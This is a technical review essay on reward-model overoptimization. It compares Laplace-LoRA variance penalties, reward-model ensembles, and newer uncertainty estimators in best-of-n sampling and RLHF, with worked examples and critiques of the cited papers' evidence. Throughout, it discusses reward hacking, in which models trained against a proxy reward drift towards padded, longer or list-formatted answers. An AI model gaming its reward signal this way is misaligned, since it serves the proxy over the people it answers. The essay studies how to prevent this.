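With N = 4 and n = 2 there are six possible pairs. The top-ranked answer ranks highest in three of them, the next in two, the third in one and the lowest in none, so the estimate is an average of their gold scores with weights 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0. If the gold scores, from the lowest-ranked answer to the highest, are 0, 1, 3 and 2, the estimate is 1.5 at n = 1, 2.17 at n = 2, 2.25 at n = 3 and 2 at n = 4. The drop at n = 4 is a small case of overoptimization, which occurs because the proxy ranks the second-best answer first.

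The estimator is unbiased, but it becomes less precise as n grows. At n = 12,500 each prompt has only one subset, so the last point on the curve is based on 1,000 selected answers. Overoptimization appears at this end of the curve. Neighbouring points also share many of the same answers, so a smooth curve isn't evidence that the estimates are precise.

### What the curves showed

With the plain MAP reward, the proxy score kept rising with n, while the gold score rose and then began to fall at very large KL divergences. Both penalties improved the gold score, most clearly at large KL divergences, where overoptimization was worst. The two penalties performed similarly, though the variance penalty may have been slightly better at lower KL divergences, a difference Yang and colleagues describe cautiously.

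They also saw the penalty's effect grow with KL divergence, and took this as a sign that Laplace-LoRA assigns more uncertainty to unfamiliar answers. That is plausible, but the penalty may also help simply by weakening selection on the proxy. Past the peak, almost anything that does this will raise the gold score, and even adding random noise to the scores could work. Shuffling the variances among the answers before subtracting them would help to separate the two explanations.

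A developer can also avoid the decline by drawing fewer answers, which takes less compute. A harder test is whether the penalized score reaches a higher gold reward than the plain proxy does at its best n. Yang and colleagues report their results as curves, without a table of values or a stated margin over the proxy's peak, so it is hard to say how much the method gains over drawing fewer answers.

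The main experiment used k values of 1, 3, 5 and 10, and an appendix goes up to 30. Large values hurt the standard-deviation rule more than the variance rule, which Yang and colleagues conclude is more robust. This difference may come partly from the units. If the leading candidates mostly had standard deviations well below 0.5, the variance rule would be milder at any given k and would need a larger k to have the same effect. With a large enough k, both rules choose the response with the lowest variance, whatever its score.

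Yang and colleagues give no procedure for choosing k. In an experiment, researchers can use the gold model to see which values work. A developer without a gold model would need fresh human judgements of the selected answers, especially for large n, because a k that works well at n = 10 has had little overoptimization to correct.

The evidence is also limited to one proxy size, a very small one, and a single language model. In the proxy-and-gold design, a flaw that the gold model shares with the proxy would still not show up as overoptimization.

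The first version of the paper makes claims only about best-of-n sampling. In the conclusion of the second version, Yang and colleagues add that their method also helps in RLHF, where they say it reaches the highest gold reward without a KL penalty. They show no results for this. Their only reinforcement learning material is the example of overoptimization with the looping answer about compliance. They write that the appendix gives settings for RLHF, but it lists them only for supervised fine-tuning and reward model training. The best-of-n results can't substitute for RLHF results, because RLHF can move a model into regions where the variances may be unreliable.

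## How the method compares with reward ensembles and other uncertainty estimates

With a reward ensemble, a developer trains several reward models and measures uncertainty by how far their scores differ, without approximating a posterior. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this defence in both best-of-n sampling and RLHF in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Yang and colleagues adapted their set-up from that paper.

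Coste and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of a small Pythia model on the same preference data. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose the five models score response C at 1, 1, 1, 1 and 3.5, and all give response D a score of 1.2. C has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 1. The mean picks C because of one high score. The minimum picks D, by 1.2 to 1. The variance penalty with a weight of 0.5, the value that worked best for best-of-n, also picks D because it lowers C to 1.0.

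With clean labels, all three rules avoided overoptimization and raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single model. Human annotators often disagree, so Coste and colleagues also ran the experiment with a quarter of the labels flipped. The gain grew to as much as 75%, but the plain mean now overoptimized, while the minimum and the variance penalty did not. These gains were measured at n = 12,500, where a single model may be well past its peak, so using a single model with fewer answers could recover part of the gain.

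Ensembles of four and five models performed about equally well, and noticeably better than ensembles of three. The two cautious rules still helped when each reward model had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the language model. Yang and colleagues tested only a much smaller reward model.

The evidence on RLHF is also stronger for ensembles. Using the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) prevented it without notably lowering gold reward, whereas a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. When Coste and colleagues trained on the ensemble's mean score with clean labels, the variance across the five models nearly tripled. This suggests that training was moving towards answers on which the models disagreed, which a useful uncertainty signal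 should detect.

### Averaging several Laplace-LoRA models

Yang and colleagues also combined the two methods. They trained several reward models with different seeds, applied Laplace-LoRA to each, and averaged the scores. With m members, the penalized score under the variance rule is

(1/m) Σ rᵢ − (k/m²) Σ Λᵢ,

where rᵢ and Λᵢ are the score and reward variance from member i. Five members with a variance of 4 each give an average with a variance of 20/25, or 0.8.

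Dividing the average member's variance by the number of members is correct if the members' errors are independent. But all the members learn from the same comparisons, so they share any gaps in that data. With 100 members and an average variance of 4, the formula gives 0.04, although the hundredth member adds no information about what annotators prefer. Underestimating the variance is less of a problem when choosing among answers, because a larger penalty weight k can compensate. With five members, for example, k = 5 subtracts the average member's full variance.

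The Laplace ensemble's formula also omits the disagreement between members, and a larger k can't make up for that. If each member's Gaussian covers one plausible region of the weights, the total variance is the average of the Λᵢ plus the variance of the members' scores. With Λᵢ = 4 for every member, the total variance is 5 for response C and 4 for response D. The formula gives 0.8 for both, so the ensemble picks C at any k, as the plain mean does.

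In the best-of-n experiment, the plain ensemble clearly outperformed a single reward model, and the Laplace ensemble did better still. Yang and colleagues show this only as curves and don't state the margin. Their plain ensemble used the mean score, so the experiment didn't test whether Laplace variances work better than the disagreement penalty of Coste and colleagues. They mention gains over ensembles in their conclusion, but in the results section they describe such a gain only for the Laplace ensemble, not for a single Laplace-LoRA model.

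### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can't reveal a mistake that all its members make. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied how often this happens. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed within each size. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times, giving 25 reward models per size. Two of the tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, used human preferences instead of labels from a gold model.

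The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 26% if they did not.

Judged by a larger reward model, summaries selected by a single reward model beat unselected ones 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble of five that varied only the fine-tuning seed and 90.0% for one that varied the pretraining seed. Coste and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both used the weaker kind of ensemble, in which every member is fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Laplace-LoRA has the same limitation because it treats the pretrained weights as known.

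Penalising disagreement between ensemble members did not improve the win rate in this test. For ensembles with different pretraining seeds, the win rate was 90.0% using the mean reward, 89.5% using the mean minus the standard deviation and 88.3% using the minimum. But the test reached a KL divergence of only 3.2 nats at n = 64, far below the 8.4 nats at which Coste and colleagues saw the mean fail on noisy labels.

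RLHF pushed the models harder. With the smallest reward models on the assistant task, Eisenstein and colleagues halved the weight of the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 and recorded how the larger reward model scored the answers:

| Reward used in training | KL weight 0.05 | KL weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Ensemble, different fine-tuning seeds | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Ensemble, different pretraining seeds | 1.75 | 1.22 |

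Every row falls, though the last falls least.

One error shared by several ensemble members was favouring answers written as lists. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the assistant data, so annotators showed no general preference for them. After RLHF, roughly half of the answers were lists. This happened with three of the five members when each was used alone as the reward, and with the ensemble of all five, even though each member was pretrained separately.

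### Could Laplace-LoRA catch a shared error?

Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that reward models err in the same direction on answers far from the training data, so an ensemble underestimates its uncertainty there. They did not test Laplace-LoRA, which measures how loosely the data constrain the weights of one training run rather than how much several runs disagree.

That difference would help if the second weight in the two-weight reward model multiplied list formatting and no training pair compared a list with another kind of answer. Training would then leave that weight roughly where pretraining put it, so five ensemble members fine-tuned from one pretrained model would reward lists equally and show no disagreement. The Laplace variance of response B, which depends on that weight, would stay at 4, so a variance penalty could still lower the response's score.

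The list error probably had a different cause. If 8% of answers on each side are lists, independently of each other, about 15% of pairs compare a list with something else. That would be about 3,000 of the roughly 22,000 pairs Eisenstein and colleagues trained on. With λ = 1 and p near 0.5, 100 such pairs would cut B's variance from 4 to 0.15, so Laplace-LoRA would assign low uncertainty to lists too. The reward models may have learned a narrower pattern, such as lists being better for certain prompts, and applied it everywhere. The variance Λ wouldn't be high in that case unless the weights behind the narrower pattern were poorly determined.

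The penalty is more likely to help with length, because Λ grows as answers move beyond the range of the data. RLHF on the ensemble doubled the length of the Reddit summaries. If the first weight in the running example, with its fitted value of 1.39, multiplies length, then an answer with gradient g in that direction scores 1.39g and has a variance of g²/17. Under the variance rule with k = 1, the penalized score rises until g is about 11.8, nearly six times the value for response A. The penalty would therefore stop extremely long answers but allow a doubling. Under the standard-deviation rule, the reward and the penalty both grow in proportion to g, so there is no turning point, and the penalized score favours longer answers whenever k is below about 5.7 and shorter ones above that.

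### Cheaper alternatives to a full ensemble

An ensemble of m reward models takes m times as much training, memory and scoring as a single model. Scoring adds little computation when the reward models are much smaller than the language model, as in the experiment by Coste and colleagues, where the language model was over thirty times the size of each reward model. The extra scoring matters when the language model and reward models are similar in size. Laplace-LoRA needs only one training run, but in timings by Lin and colleagues, each prediction takes about as long as running an ensemble of four or five models.

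A LoRA ensemble keeps one frozen model and trains a separate set of small matrices for each member. Five members with 6 million weights each would add only 30 million weights to a model of 7 billion, though scoring still takes one pass per member. Yang and colleagues cite work by Shun Zhang and colleagues (2024) in which LoRA ensembles matched full ensembles in best-of-n sampling, while ensembles of final layers gave limited improvements. They also cite Zhai and colleagues (2023), who found ordinary LoRA ensembles too uniform and added a training term to make the members differ more. This helps only if the extra disagreement appears mainly where the scores are wrong.

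Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) had more success with final layers in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*. Their reward model has one shared network with three output layers and uses the lowest of the three scores. In RLHF with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, it reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate models. Unlike methods that freeze the network and vary only the last layer, this one trains the shared network together with the output layers. Taking the lowest score may also have helped, so the result doesn't show that the three output layers measure uncertainty well.

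AdvPO, which searches for the worst plausible final-layer weights, needs even less compute because it uses a single output layer and no ensemble. However, it can't represent uncertainty about what the lower layers have learned, and most of the uncertainty in the first tests of Laplace-LoRA was in those layers.

WARM (Ramé and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of several reward models into one. Scoring then takes a single pass and the reward is steadier, but there are no separate scores to compare, so WARM gives no measure of uncertainty. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) compares WARM in RLHF with a method that copies parts of a network into eight "experts", trains them on preferences and merges them into one model. With a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model, the versions that used four or six experts at a time, plus one that was always active, generally earned higher gold rewards than WARM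 or the three ensemble rules of Coste and colleagues. These versions' gold scores still fell after a peak, but ended well above those of an ordinary reward model.

However, the ordinary reward models in that paper were weak. On one dataset of human preferences about helpfulness, the 1.1-billion-parameter baseline chose the preferred answer only 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The mean of an ensemble scored 55.0% and the best merged model 57.6%. Improvements over such a weak baseline may not hold for a stronger one.

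The methods differ mainly in which weights they treat as uncertain:

| Method | What varies | Cost of scoring one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, different pretraining seeds | All weights, from pretraining on | One pass per member |
| Ensemble, different fine-tuning seeds | Output layer's starting weights and data order | One pass per member |
| LoRA ensemble | Small added matrices | One pass per member |
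| Several output layers | Output layers on a shared network | One pass |
| Laplace-LoRA | LoRA weights near one solution | One pass plus gradients |
| WARM | Nothing once the weights are averaged | One pass |

### Newer estimates of reward uncertainty

*RewardUQ*, from February 2026, compares four estimators on the same data: an ensemble of small output networks, a LoRA ensemble, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network, and a Bayesian linear head, which applies the Laplace approximation only to the final layer. Its score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals around the two answers' rewards don't overlap.

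The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of output networks on UltraFeedback, one of the three training datasets. The starting model mattered more than the method. Some runs started from general Qwen3 models and others from versions already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The two methods that keep the network frozen, including the Bayesian head, did much better when they started from the reward models. When they started from general models, they did worse than the two methods that train the network itself. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that much of the relevant variation comes from pretraining.

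*RewardUQ* cites Laplace-LoRA but does not test it, and the Bayesian head is not a close substitute. To save computation, the Bayesian head drops the factor p(1 − p) and so counts every training pair equally. In the two-weight example with 100 pairs at p = 0.99, this would reduce response A's variance to 0.04 instead of 2. The comparison also covers only prediction, with no best-of-n or reinforcement learning runs, so it can't be used to rank the methods as defences against overoptimization.

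The reward model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) reads labelled comparisons as examples before it scores a new pair, and its weights stay fixed. It gives each answer a utility and an evidence score. The two utilities set the predicted probability that one answer is preferred, and the two evidence scores set how tightly a Beta distribution, a standard distribution over probabilities, clusters around that value. Going from one example to 64 raised accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, from 60.5% to 70.8%. An ordinary reward model scored 70.2% without examples, so the method's advantage lies more in following new preferences than in accuracy.

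This distribution describes a pair, whereas Λ describes the score of one response. It also seems a poor indicator of unfamiliar answers. Hong and colleagues prove that the concentration that minimizes their loss on a training pair depends only on the prior, the number of examples and a fixed setting. With eight examples and their preferred setting, it is 82 for every pair, however unusual. Any difference in confidence between pairs must therefore come from the network not reaching that optimum. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a reward that multiplies utility by evidence led to 53.8% accuracy with one value of the setting and 50.2% with another, compared with 51.4% for an ordinary reward model. Neither experiment tested the kind of overoptimization that Yang and colleagues studied.

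Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, designed their uncertainty estimate for reinforcement learning from the start. They use GRPO, a widely used algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer by how many standard deviations its reward is from the group's mean. In their example, a prompt asks for a brief tip. A good short answer receives a reward of 8, but a padded one receives 20 and raises the group mean to 9. The good answer's normalised score is then −0.15 and the padded answer's is +1.66, so training favours padding.

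Their reward model predicts a range for each reward, which they widen or narrow on held-out data until it contains about 90% of the true ratings. They convert the width into a noise variance and multiply each answer's result by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance),

where the signal variance is the part of the spread in the group's rewards that noise doesn't explain. If the noise variance is nine times the signal variance, the answer keeps a tenth of its influence. This shrinks high and low results alike towards zero, so it is closer than a penalty to a proper correction for the winner's curse.

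But the ranges have to cover ratings, and ratings vary when annotators disagree, so a wide range can reflect label noise as well as a lack of data. The abstract reports less reward hacking, yet the experiments measure only prediction on existing datasets. On the half of UltraFeedback's test answers with the narrowest ranges, the predictions explained 79% of the variance in ratings. An ensemble explained 63% on its own most certain half, and a model without uncertainty estimates explained 56% on a random half. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests in reinforcement learning to future work and warn that the ranges may become unreliable there, because the held-out data come from the training distribution and reinforcement learning moves the model's answers away from it.
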